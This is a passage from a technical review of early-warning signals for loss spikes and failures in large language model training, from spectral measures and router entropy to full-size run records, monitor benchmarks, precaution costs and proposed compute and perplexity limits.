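Once $aM$ exceeds one, the bound grows exponentially with depth. In a 24-layer network with $a = 0.8$, the bound is about 0.5 at $M = 1.2$ and about 99 at $M = 1.5$. If $M$ came from a single weight matrix of fixed Frobenius norm, a 36% fall in that matrix's stable rank would be enough to raise $M$ from 1.2 to 1.5.

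However, the bound does not always hold. The proof repeatedly applies an inequality for two matrices, but the signal reaching layer 3 depends on the product of layers 1 and 2, not on layer 2 alone. Suppose layers 1 and 3 each pass only one direction, stretched by $M$, while layer 2 stretches two perpendicular directions by $M$ and $0.99M$. If both alignments are 45 degrees, the formula gives a gain of at least $0.5M^3$, but the two routes through layer 2 can nearly cancel and leave $0.005M^3$. The formula is reliable when one direction dominates in every layer. That may well be the case shortly before a collapse, and in the 5-million-parameter model the bound did follow the measured gradient norm closely. Ren and colleagues present the mechanism as sufficient for failure in the cases they studied, but not as necessary for every failure.

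The stable rank dropped sharply around step 20,000, and the run failed around step 30,000. The gradient norm, which every training program already records, began to climb at about the same point as the drop, so the stable rank gave little additional warning.

As with RKSP, the evidence for the remedy is stronger than the evidence for the warning signal. Every 100 steps, the MSign optimizer sets all nonzero singular values of a weight matrix to the same value and then restores the matrix's Frobenius norm. Ren and colleagues tested it on four models that had failed under AdamW, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and all four trained without failing. Throughput fell by 5% to 7% in the three larger models. In the two smallest models, applying MSign only to the attention matrices was enough to prevent failure, but applying it only to the feed-forward matrices was not.

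These results do not prove that stable rank is the cause. Flattening the singular values of the query and key matrices also shrinks the largest ones, which limits the attention logits, and logit growth could instead explain the failures. The two billion-parameter models also failed after only 2,000 to 3,000 steps, close to the end of warm-up, so their failures look more like those from a badly chosen learning rate than those that occur late in long runs.

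### Inputs that all fall on one side

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, compare the weights with the data passing through them. For each input $h_i$ to a weight matrix, they compute the cosine with $u_1$, the input direction that the matrix stretches most:

$$\mathrm{SA}_i = \frac{h_i \cdot u_1}{\|h_i\|\,\|u_1\|}$$

In a healthy layer, some inputs give positive values and others negative ones, so the layer's strongest feature distinguishes between them. The warning sign is a shift of these values to one side of zero. Which side is arbitrary, because the sign of $u_1$ is arbitrary. When the inputs share a direction, their contributions to the gradient can add up instead of cancelling, and the largest singular value grows.

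Qiu and colleagues derive this growth for a plain network without attention, assuming that the inputs lie almost exactly along $u_1$. Their alarms went off long before the inputs were that closely aligned, when the mean cosine between the inputs and $u_1$ was about −0.2. At that value, $u_1$ accounts for roughly 4% of an input's squared length. The derivation therefore applies more to a possible end point of the process than to the stage at which the signal appeared.

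They tested the method on two failures they induced. The first was the known FlashAttention failure in a 12-layer GPT-2. The cosines for one key matrix shifted to one side between steps 6,581 and 6,671, some 4,300 steps before the loss exploded around step 11,000. The largest singular value of the second layer's attention weights looked abnormal only from about step 8,000. The second failure was in Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained at a learning rate of 0.005, where the cosines shifted by step 76 and the loss exploded around step 647. In a stable run of each model, the cosines stayed centered on zero over the same steps.

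Stable rank did poorly in both tests. In GPT-2 it was about 9 whether or not the run later failed. In Qwen2.5 it stayed near 400 until just before the explosion. Qiu and colleagues call it unreliable. This contradicts *MSign* only if all failures have the same cause. Stable rank may also have done poorly because a weight matrix changes slowly and still mostly reflects earlier training. Huang and colleagues' experiments support this explanation.

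### The spectrum of recent attention updates

In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability*, Huang and colleagues start with a particular fault, biased rounding in attention, and look for where it has a lasting effect. The rounding adds nearly the same low-rank error to the query and key weights at every step, so they subtract the weights of 500 steps earlier from the current weights and examine only the difference.

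The attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so they follow the change in that product. With $W_Q$ and $W_K$ taken at the start of the 500-step window,

$$\Delta F = \underbrace{\Delta W_Q W_K^\top + W_Q\,\Delta W_K^\top}_{\text{first-order part}} + \Delta W_Q\,\Delta W_K^\top$$

To describe the spectrum, they use an effective rank based on all the singular values:

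$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank and a stable rank of 4. Values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2.3 and a stable rank of 1.33. A fall in either number means that recent updates are concentrating in a few directions. Although the product is a large matrix, its nonzero singular values can be computed from a small matrix no wider than twice the head dimension, which made the calculation about 50 times faster at a width of 2,000.

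Huang and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts transformer with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active per token. They injected a fault by truncating two quantities in the backward pass of attention to two, one or zero fraction bits. Truncating to zero bits rounds each number's magnitude down to a power of two, so 1.9 becomes 1.

In the run with no fraction bits, the loss turned upward near step 19,000. By step 15,000 the following measurements stood at these shares of their values in an identical run without the fault:

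| Measurement on the attention weights | Share of healthy value |
|---|---|
| Stable rank of recent updates | 51% |
| Effective rank of recent updates | 87% |
| Stable rank of the weights themselves | 96% |
| Effective rank of the weights themselves | 97% |
| Size of recent updates | 104% |

The lead time was about 4,000 steps, during which the loss and gradient norm kept falling and accuracy on a benchmark kept rising. The third row may also explain why Qiu and colleagues saw no warning sign in the stable rank of GPT-2's weights, since the training failure they studied had a similar source.

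Milder faults were easier to see in the product of the query and key matrices than in the separate matrices. With one fraction bit left, the loss turned upward at step 36,000. At step 35,000, the effective rank of the separate query and key updates was 17% below that of the healthy run, and the effective rank of the first-order change in the query-key product was 26% below. With two bits left, the gaps were 3.5% and 9.9%, and Huang and colleagues report no upturn. An alarm set at a 9% gap in the product would have gone off in that run too, and whether it would have been false depends on what the run would have done later.

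All of these figures require comparison with a second copy of the model training without the fault, because healthy updates can be low-rank too and the absolute level means little. An engineer training a very large model does not have that second copy. A smaller model or an earlier stretch of the same run might serve as a reference, but nobody has shown that either is steady enough.

### Router entropy, and why router similarity misleads

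The second monitor Huang and colleagues propose is for the router in a mixture-of-experts model. The router keeps one weight vector $w_i$ per expert, scores a token $x$ by $w_i \cdot x$, and applies a softmax to get probabilities $p_i$. Some teams track how similar the vectors $w_i$ are, because they take similar vectors to mean redundant experts.

The similarity between two experts' vectors can change without affecting routing. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), whose cosine is 0.96. Each token's two scores change by the same amount, which the softmax cancels, so the token goes to each expert with the same probability as before.

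The same is true of released models. The average similarity is about 0 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.51 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, yet their routing probabilities are equally spread out. Huang and colleagues therefore measure the spread directly by computing the entropy of each token's routing probabilities, using the same formula that Zhai and colleagues applied to attention weights.

For the 128 experts in the test model, the maximum entropy per token is $\ln 128 \approx 4.85$. A value near zero means that one expert takes nearly all the weight for that token. Counting how many tokens each expert receives can miss this collapse. For example, if 128 tokens each go with certainty to a different expert, the load is perfectly balanced even though every token's entropy is zero.

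Entropy can fall through feedback. If an expert already scores highest for some kind of token and the gradient raises its score further, each step widens its lead in proportion to the learning rate. The random part of a step has variance proportional to $\eta^2/B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $B$ is the batch size, so cutting the batch from 384 sequences to 24 quadruples its standard deviation.

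The experiments broadly followed this account. Without the usual penalty for unbalanced loads, higher learning rates made entropy fall earlier and further. With the penalty, entropy recovered in several runs but stayed low at the highest learning rate, 0.05. At a rate of 0.01, it recovered with a batch size of 384 but ended much lower with 96 or 24. These tests show that entropy responds to harsh settings, but not how long before a failure it falls or how often it falls without one.

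No single entropy level can serve as a warning threshold. Among the released models that Huang and colleagues examined, average entropy ranged from 94% of the maximum down to 49% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a working model.

The two monitors are more clearly useful for diagnosis, where an engineer who already knows that something is wrong could use them to decide where to look. In the run with no fraction bits, router entropy at step 15,000 was within 0.6% of its value in the healthy run, while the query-key spectrum was about 13% lower. Removing the load penalty at low learning rates changed router entropy by about 16% and the query-key spectrum by less than 2%.

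### Trying an update before trusting it

*Transport Instability Coordinates for Early-Warning Tests of Training Loss Spikes* is about fast spikes, which a comparison over 500 steps would probably miss. At chosen steps, the program freezes the optimizer's state, draws several small batches and computes the AdamW update each would cause. It temporarily applies each "ghost" update and records how far the network's representations of a fixed set of probe inputs move and how the loss on those inputs changes. The coordinates summarize the movement, including its total size, whether it concentrates in a few directions and whether it raises the loss.

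The argument for this approach is that the size of a weight update is a poor guide to its effect, since the same change may barely alter what the network computes at one time and disrupt it at another. Bai and colleagues also propose a metric for predicting the loss spikes that Adam causes.

A hazard model uses only past measurements of the coordinates to estimate the probability of a spike in a coming window of steps. In transformers trained at critical learning rates, it beat forecasts based on the loss trend, the gradient norm, the update size and Adam's averages when every method was allowed the same number of false alerts. This limit makes the comparison fair, because a method cannot improve its result by raising more alarms. A second study, of PolyPythias-410M, related the coordinates to stretches of training already known to be abnormal, so it explained them after the fact.

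### From an early change to a usable alarm

| Measurement | Models used to test the warning | Lead time | Check on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-unit spectral mass (RKSP) | Up to 350 million parameters | Whole run | 133 stable runs, 130 of them with normalization that the failing runs lacked |
| Stable rank and Jacobian alignment (MSign) | 5 million | About 10,000 steps before failure, but little before the gradient norm | None on ordinary healthy runs |
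| Spectral Alignment | GPT-2 with 12 layers; Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion | About 4,300 and 570 steps | Two stable runs |
| Query-key update spectrum | 8 billion, 1 billion active | About 4,000 steps | One healthy run, also used as the reference |
| Router entropy | 8 billion, 1 billion active | Not measured | None |
| Transport Instability Coordinates | Transformers at critical learning rates | A set window ahead | Fixed budget of false alerts |

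The last column is the weakest part of this evidence. If a monitor raises no alarm in two healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate per run could still be as high as 78%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 healthy runs without an alarm.

Qiu and colleagues chose which weight matrix to examine after seeing where each failing run had gone wrong. An engineer monitoring a run in progress would have to watch every matrix, which makes false alarms more likely. A model with 60 layers and seven matrices per layer has 420 matrices. If each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at a given check, independently of the others, 34% of checks would raise at least one.

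In many comparisons, an apparent warning signal may also reflect the cause of the failure rather than the approaching failure itself. The failing Qwen2.5 run had five times the learning rate of the stable one, so an early shift in the cosines might only reflect the higher learning rate. The same problem affects any study that injects a fault and then observes an internal change before the loss moves. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) disturbed training runs in reinforcement learning and language modeling in several ways, such as a jump in the learning rate or a reversed gradient. A combined measure of the internal state deviated before performance collapsed. But the disturbance came first by design, so some internal deviation was bound to precede the collapse. Zhang and colleagues describe their result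 as a retrospective ordering of events, not a forecast.

Koopman Spectral Shaping and MSign provide stronger evidence that the quantity plays a causal role, because changing it prevented failures. But a cause of failure can still be a poor warning sign. In the noisy-data experiments, for example, some runs crossed the attention-logit threshold without diverging.

Those experiments also suggest a fairer test, which is to compare runs that are near the border of stability and differ only in their random seed. If a monitor with a threshold fixed beforehand could distinguish the runs that fail from those that don't, it would be detecting something about the individual run and not just its settings. This test would be practical with models of a few hundred million parameters.

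A method that detects injected faults could still fail in a very large run. Injected faults are constant and often severe, while a real one may be weak, intermittent or of a kind nobody has seen. Spontaneous spikes can also come when abnormal behavior is hardest to define. In the full-size run that *K2-V2* documents, most came in the first 40% of training, when internal quantities are still changing quickly for healthy reasons. Of the methods here, only the coordinates from ghost updates have been tested on known abnormal stretches in runs without deliberate disturbances, and only in retrospect.

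For sudden failures, engineers may not need a forecast. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) proposes a controller that checks each update against a separate signal, such as the loss on a small validation set. If the update does too much damage, the controller rejects it and restores the last accepted copy of the weights. This works only if the damage is visible immediately. With the rounding fault that Huang and colleagues injected, the loss kept falling for thousands of steps, so a controller that monitored the loss would probably have accepted the slightly wrong updates.

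## What the records of full-size runs show about spikes and warnings

Researchers have tested most of these signals only on small models or on faults they introduced themselves. Records of full-size runs are rarer because few laboratories publish what went wrong.

For years, engineers relied mainly on two accounts from 2022. In one, Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google reported roughly 20 loss spikes in PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. They restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the data, as Farid recounts. In the other, *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe a 175-billion-parameter model at Meta. Hardware failures alone forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months. The loss also diverged, and the run recovered when the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Meta released the full day-to-day logbook with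 the model, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*.

The OPT team noticed that when the loss diverged, the loss-scaling factor crashed to zero and the activations of the final layer grew sharply. The model's weights were in FP16, a 16-bit format with a narrow range, so the program multiplied the loss by this large factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, and cut the factor whenever gradients overflowed. The team restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank. They could check the second condition only by training past the restart point, so they could use it to choose a checkpoint but not to forecast the failure.

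### Counting the spikes

*K2-Horizon* documents every pretraining run of six models, including the branches that engineers abandoned. It counts spikes with the z-score from *K2-V2*, which divides the loss's distance above its recent median by its typical fluctuation. In the 375-billion-parameter model, that fluctuation was about 0.012 at the time of the mild spike from 0.89 to 1.07, so

$$z = \frac{1.07 - 0.89}{0.012} = 15$$

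The threshold of 5 corresponds to a loss of 0.95. If the noise in the loss followed a normal distribution, a run of 1.1 million steps would cross the threshold by chance about 0.3 times. Real loss noise probably has heavier tails, but chance is unlikely to explain counts in the hundreds.

A rollback in this table goes back by more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints:

| Run | Steps | Spikes on the final path | Spikes on abandoned branches | Share of spikes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
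|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion, sparse | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 4.6 |

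The number of spikes is a poor guide to how serious a run's instability is. The 3.7-billion-parameter model had more than twice as many spikes as the 32-billion-parameter model but needed only one rollback, compared with 13 for the larger model. Most spikes in the largest model were short, and half of those on the final path in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer. A few were very large, with z-scores of up to about 950. During one spike on an abandoned branch, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. Engineers rolled the run back about 2,100 steps, and the second attempt passed the same point smoothly.

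Rollbacks can discard a lot of training. The longest, in the 7-billion-parameter model, discarded 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens. In the largest model, the longest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens.

In the largest run, 69% of the spikes in phase 1 and 35% of those in phase 2 occurred on branches that did not lead to the finished model. The phase 1 figure exaggerates the number of separate problems, because the K2 Team counted a spike again each time a restart ran into it, and one stretch of training needed more than forty restarts. Even so, a loss curve that follows only the final path can make a run look more stable than it was.

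Spike records are hard to compare across laboratories. Kimi K2's published curve has no spikes, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), about a sparse model with 11 billion active parameters, reports only one. The model's developers credit this to fixes they found by monitoring the optimizer and the individual experts. Neither curve can be compared directly with K2-Horizon's totals, because those include abandoned branches.

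### Spikes and the learning-rate schedule

The 70-billion-parameter model in *K2-V2* had the vast majority of its spikes in the first 40% of its run, and its learning rate fell along a cosine curve from early in training. All the K2-Horizon models except the smallest held their peak learning rate until the end of pretraining, and their spikes were spread much more evenly. The smallest model's learning rate decayed, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of its run.

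The K2 Team therefore hypothesizes that a long stretch at the peak learning rate lets spikes continue late into training. The smallest model also differs from the others in vocabulary and amount of data, but the 70-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, so small size is unlikely to be the explanation. The hypothesis fits Cai and colleagues' finding that a large enough cut in the learning rate moves training away from the edge of stability.

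After pretraining, the largest model trained for 57,000 more steps on longer texts. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak over the first 32,500 steps, then stayed constant. The last 24,500 steps had ten spikes, none with a z-score above 5.8, and one rollback. The data and text length also changed, so the lower rate may not fully explain these results. To isolate the effect of the learning rate, one could train two copies of a model on the same batches, one with a constant rate and one with a decaying rate.

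### How much the gradient norm reveals

The K2 Team also tested whether the gradient norm gives warning of a spike. For each step of the largest run, the team modeled the probability that a spike would begin, allowing for recent spikes and restarts. The gradient norm clearly helped predict a spike only in the ten steps just before it. When the logarithm of the gradient norm was one standard deviation higher in that window, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. Earlier readings, up to 100 steps before the spike, did not improve the forecast.

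Those multipliers apply to a very small probability. Phase 1 had 267 spikes in at least 210,000 steps, so a spike began at no more than about one step in 800. Three standard deviations would multiply the odds by $1.9^3$, or about 7, but the chance of a spike at the next step would still be below 1%. The great majority of alarms at that level would therefore be false.

The K2 Team does not treat the rise as an independent warning, because it comes so close to the spike that it may be part of the spike itself. Ren and colleagues saw the same order of events in the four failing models they used to test MSign, where gradients exploded immediately before each loss spike, reaching values between 10 and 10 million. A program could respond within ten steps, which is too little time for an engineer.

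The monitor on the largest run reacted to high losses rather than forecasting them. Every 30 minutes it read the recent losses, and it triggered a restart if ten consecutive losses all exceeded 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. The first condition excludes isolated jumps such as the one to 1.07. But fixed thresholds need resetting whenever the normal loss changes. In phase 2, which used a different mix of text, the loss averaged 1.01 by step 50,000, so healthy training would have met the first condition most of the time.

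### What happens when a spike is replayed

Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from its checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. Engineers then restarted from step 196,000, and the run passed the steps where it had spiked. Four later restarts from step 199,500 also passed them.

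One of six attempts succeeded before the deeper rollback, and all five succeeded after it. If the rollback had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, though this figure is rough because the five successes were not fully independent. The state of the model and its optimizer therefore mattered. If the replay used the same batches, those batches were not enough to cause a spike by themselves.

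It is harder to show that the batches mattered at all. Five spikes within five steps of one another suggest a difficult batch, but an instability already growing in the checkpoint could also take about 40 steps to surface each time. Skipping batches got the PaLM run past its spikes, but Chowdhery and colleagues found that the same batches caused no spike when replayed from other checkpoints. The most likely explanation for both records is that a spike requires both a vulnerable model and a batch that sets it off, so changing either one can prevent it.

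Spikes returned in the K2-Horizon run near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 and continued only after a rollback to step 200,000. The K2 Team deliberately lets the monitor restart repeatedly from the same checkpoint, so that engineers can recognize a suspect checkpoint by its repeated failures.

Other evidence also suggests that the model's state plays the larger role. In their study of rounding error, Chen and colleagues tried a version of PaLM's remedy, skipping any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above its recent level and restoring the earlier optimizer state, but the spikes came back later. *EnergyCal* (2026) replayed two sharp rises in the loss of a mixture-of-experts model, making 14 attempts that each changed a single optimizer update, and none rescued the run. The two events were not a random sample,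 but the result is what one would expect if the vulnerability builds up over many updates.

The K2-Horizon models with 3.7 and 36 billion parameters support the same conclusion. They trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same peak learning rate, but one had 226 spikes and the other had 33. The models differ in depth and in how they use experts, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. The training logs are public, so anyone could check whether the two models spiked at the same steps more often than chance would predict. If they did, the batches at those steps would be worth examining.

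Some spikes do come from the data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on another mixture-of-experts model, traces two spikes at the very start of training to text with almost no variety, such as one token repeated through an entire sequence. The same log contains 16 regular dips in the loss per training phase, where duplicated documents briefly made prediction easier but did no measurable harm.

Engineers have built the two-part explanation into how they respond to spikes. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a system, used for a 300-billion-parameter model, that skips the update when it detects a spike and mixes the same text into later batches. This would only postpone the damage if the text were harmful regardless of the model's state. If the spike persists, the system also lowers the learning rate for that step. DeepSeek's automated response is to roll back a short way and switch on the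 routing method that uses older weights. That method makes training about 20% slower while it runs, but it runs only after spikes, so the overall slowdown is negligible.

### A test on a hundred failed runs

K2-Horizon covers only six models from one team. Zhao and colleagues sampled more broadly in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They drew their 100 failed runs from 358 public runs with a visible failure, and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source. The runs include pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A run counted as failed if its loss jumped and did not recover, its reward collapsed, its numbers became infinite or undefined, or its KL divergence rose sharply. KL divergence measures how far a model's predictions differ from those of a reference model, typically the one it started from.

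In the first test, a monitor used a stretch of the log to estimate how likely the run was to fail. The stretch covered 10% of the training budget and ended at a fixed distance before the failure. In the second test, the monitor checked each run at up to four points and could raise one alarm, with a threshold set to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs.

| Monitor | AUROC, 2% of budget ahead | AUROC, 10% ahead | Failures caught in second test | Median lead time, share of budget |
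|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on loss jumps | – | – | 17% | 8% |
| Rule based on gradient norm | – | – | 30% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 36% | 9% |
| Decision trees on curve statistics | 0.72 | 0.65 | 41% | 60% |

The rule based on loss jumps was no better than guessing, since random alarms on a fifth of all runs would catch about 20% of the failures. An alarm based on a KL divergence threshold caught 51%, but 38 of the failures were defined by that same criterion.

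The decision trees raised alarms so early that they were probably detecting a risky kind of run rather than the approach of a particular failure. The language models seem to have made a similar mistake. They cited the run's settings in 77% of the false alarms Zhao and colleagues examined. For correct early alarms the figure was 50%, and the models cited the curve's shape and the gradient norm instead. Given just the settings, or just the first 10% of the run, GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model reached an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56.

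A third of the runs in this test failed. Suppose instead that 10 of 100 runs fail. The best monitor would then catch about 4 of the 10 failures and raise about 18 false alarms among the 90 healthy runs, so only about 4 of its 22 alarms would be real. The lack of an alarm would not be very reassuring either, since about 6 of the 78 runs without one would fail, or 7.7%, compared with 10% of all runs.

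Stopping every run that set off an alarm would waste more compute than it saved. On average, it would save 20% of the budget of each failing run, counting missed failures as zero, but lose 17% of the budget of each healthy one. If 10 of 100 runs failed, the savings would equal 2 full runs and the losses about 15. The savings and losses would balance only if about 46% of runs failed. Using alarms only to prompt an engineer to look at the run would be much easier to justify.

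These figures apply only loosely to large pretraining runs, because many of the failures are specific to reinforcement learning and the public logs come from runs of many kinds and sizes. A team with dense logs of its own earlier runs might do better.

### Why the loss moves late

Part of the reason is that the logged loss is an average over the batch. Each batch of the largest K2-Horizon model contained 4,096 sequences. If the model failed completely on one of them, with a loss of 10 instead of 0.89, the batch average would rise by only 0.002, a fifth of the normal fluctuation. About 27 sequences in the same batch would have to fail like this to reach the spike threshold. A fault that affects only a rare kind of text can therefore grow for a long time without showing in the log.

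Feedback shortens the warning further. Suppose an instability causes excess loss that grows by 50% every step. The excess crosses the spike threshold at 0.06, and 11 steps later it is more than 4.5, the size of the rise in the wide excursion to 5.4. The instability may have been growing for much longer, but nearly all of its visible growth happens in those last steps. This growth rate is an assumption, though it would fit a gradient norm that is informative for only ten steps.

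If a spike also requires a particular batch, part of the cause is missing from the log until training reaches that batch. Better analysis of past losses cannot reveal that part, although an engineer could screen upcoming text for obvious problems such as endlessly repeated tokens.

Damage to a model also doesn't always show in the loss. During the later training of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, scores on the MMLU-Pro and GSM8K benchmarks fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points at one checkpoint. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint.

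The internal monitors described in the previous section avoid some of these limits by measuring the fault more directly, but their warnings can also come late. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes first attempts at training a large sparse model in which the loss fell as expected while the routing of tokens to experts slowly drifted. The team was tracking MaxVio, which measures how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average. MaxVio stayed stable and then climbed suddenly, when the experts were already collapsing. Lowering the learning rate at that point, along with several other changes, did not save the run.

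## What predictability means for planning training runs and for safety forecasts

During most of Arcee's failed attempts, a forecast of the loss would have looked right, but a forecast that the run would stay stable would have been wrong. Safety rules are mostly about what the finished model will be able or inclined to do, and forecasting that is a separate problem.

A loss forecast assumes a stable run because researchers fit it to small runs that finished normally. The shared loss curves of Bergsma and colleagues also describe healthy training. If a lab is 90% sure that a healthy run will end within 0.01 of the forecast, and it puts the chance of failure at 10%, it should be only 81% sure that the run will end within that range.

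Labs can't tell what a model can do from a stable run or a known loss. The loss is an average over all the text, so a rare skill hardly affects it. If one token in 10,000 comes from solutions to some hard kind of problem, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5, the average falls by 0.00025. The model could go from failing at such problems to solving them, but no loss forecast is precise enough to show so small a change. Labs also train models further with reinforcement learning, which changes their abilities and behavior after the pretraining loss is fixed.

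### What precautions are worth

A lab pays for most precautions whether or not the run would have failed. To compare them, suppose a run costs 100 units of compute and has a 20% chance of one serious failure. A failure forces the lab to repeat 40 units of training on average, after which the run succeeds. Suppose also that every option ends at the same loss, and that:

- A lower learning rate cuts the chance of failure to 8% but needs 5 more units of training.
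- Pilot runs cost 3 units and cut the chance to 12%, because they reveal some bad settings.
- Keeping more old checkpoints costs 0.5 units and reduces the repeated training to 30 units, because a sound checkpoint is closer to the fault.
- Monitoring costs 0.5 units. It catches 41% of failures and raises a false alarm in a fifth of healthy runs, like the best monitor in Zhao and colleagues' test. A caught failure costs 10 units, and a false alarm costs 1 unit of checking.

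These figures are invented, apart from the monitor's two rates. The expected extra cost is the price of the precaution, plus the chance of failure times the training repeated, plus any false alarms:

| Precaution | Calculation | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 × 40 | 8.0 |
| Lower learning rate | 5 + 0.08 × 40 | 8.2 |
| Pilot runs | 3 + 0.12 × 40 | 7.8 |
| More old checkpoints | 0.5 + 0.20 × 30 | 6.5 |
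| Monitoring | 0.5 + 0.20 × (0.41 × 10 + 0.59 × 40) + 0.80 × 0.20 × 1 | 6.2 |

Monitoring is the best option here only because a false alarm causes little loss. If each one caused a loss of more than about 12 units, for instance because engineers rolled back a healthy run, monitoring would be worse than taking no precaution.

The decision to use a lower learning rate is a close one. If it always cuts the risk of failure by 60%, it is worthwhile once the original risk exceeds 21%. A lab that trained 20 pilot models and saw four fail would estimate 20%, but the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. The pilots would therefore not show whether the lower learning rate is worthwhile, even if small models failed exactly as often as the large one. Keeping old checkpoints is easier to justify because their value depends less on the exact failure rate.

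The calculation also leaves out faults that nobody notices. A run with such a fault counts as a success, even though the lab gets a worse model than it paid for.

### Rules that apply before the model exists

A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the safety frameworks that some developers have published. In these frameworks, developers name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical skills to make and use biological weapons, and set out how and when they will test for them. Testing at intervals makes sense only if capabilities don't jump too far between tests. That assumption is inferred from how the frameworks operate, and a smooth loss curve does not confirm it.

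The EU AI Act relies on a more predictable quantity, training compute. It treats a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations as posing systemic risk unless the provider successfully argues otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also commit to running lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life, which they may define by training compute.

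A lab chooses its compute budget, so it can forecast compute better than any other quantity. But compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants assessments to begin earlier and cover more. Under the principles for legislation he outlines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they start training a new frontier model. The government could block training that presents an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the principles at length and supports most of them.

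There is no model to test on the first day of training, so the assessment would have to rest on earlier models, the training plan and a forecast of capabilities, which is the weakest of the forecasts available. Inspectors can, however, check a data center's security before a run starts. Lifland expects decisions about blocking training to be contested, given the state of the science, but still thinks the government should have the power to make them.

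Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. This rule depends far less on forecasting because evaluators can measure the model once it exists, though someone still has to decide whether it is "significantly" more capable than the last one.

### A limit on loss

OpenAI's proposal uses the loss itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that labs should share a measure of how well their models predict text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

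$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\mathcal{L}}, \qquad \text{log-perplexity} = \mathcal{L}$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. These are log-perplexities, since perplexity cannot be below 1.

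Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the idea a week later. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post doesn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty.

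To respect such a limit without wasting a run, a lab has to forecast the final loss before training. Stopping when the measured loss reaches the limit would also require some forecasting, because the loss usually drops further when a lab lowers the learning rate at the end of training. A checkpoint just above the limit may therefore need only a short extra run to cross it.

Because forecasts have errors, a lab must also leave a margin between its target and the limit. Suppose the limit is a log-perplexity of 0.70 and the forecast has a standard error of 0.005. To be 95% sure of not crossing the limit, the lab must aim for about 0.708. How much time this margin represents depends on how fast the field is progressing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores. Log-perplexity fell by about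 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The margin equals about 19 days of progress at the newer rate, compared with more than four months at the older one.

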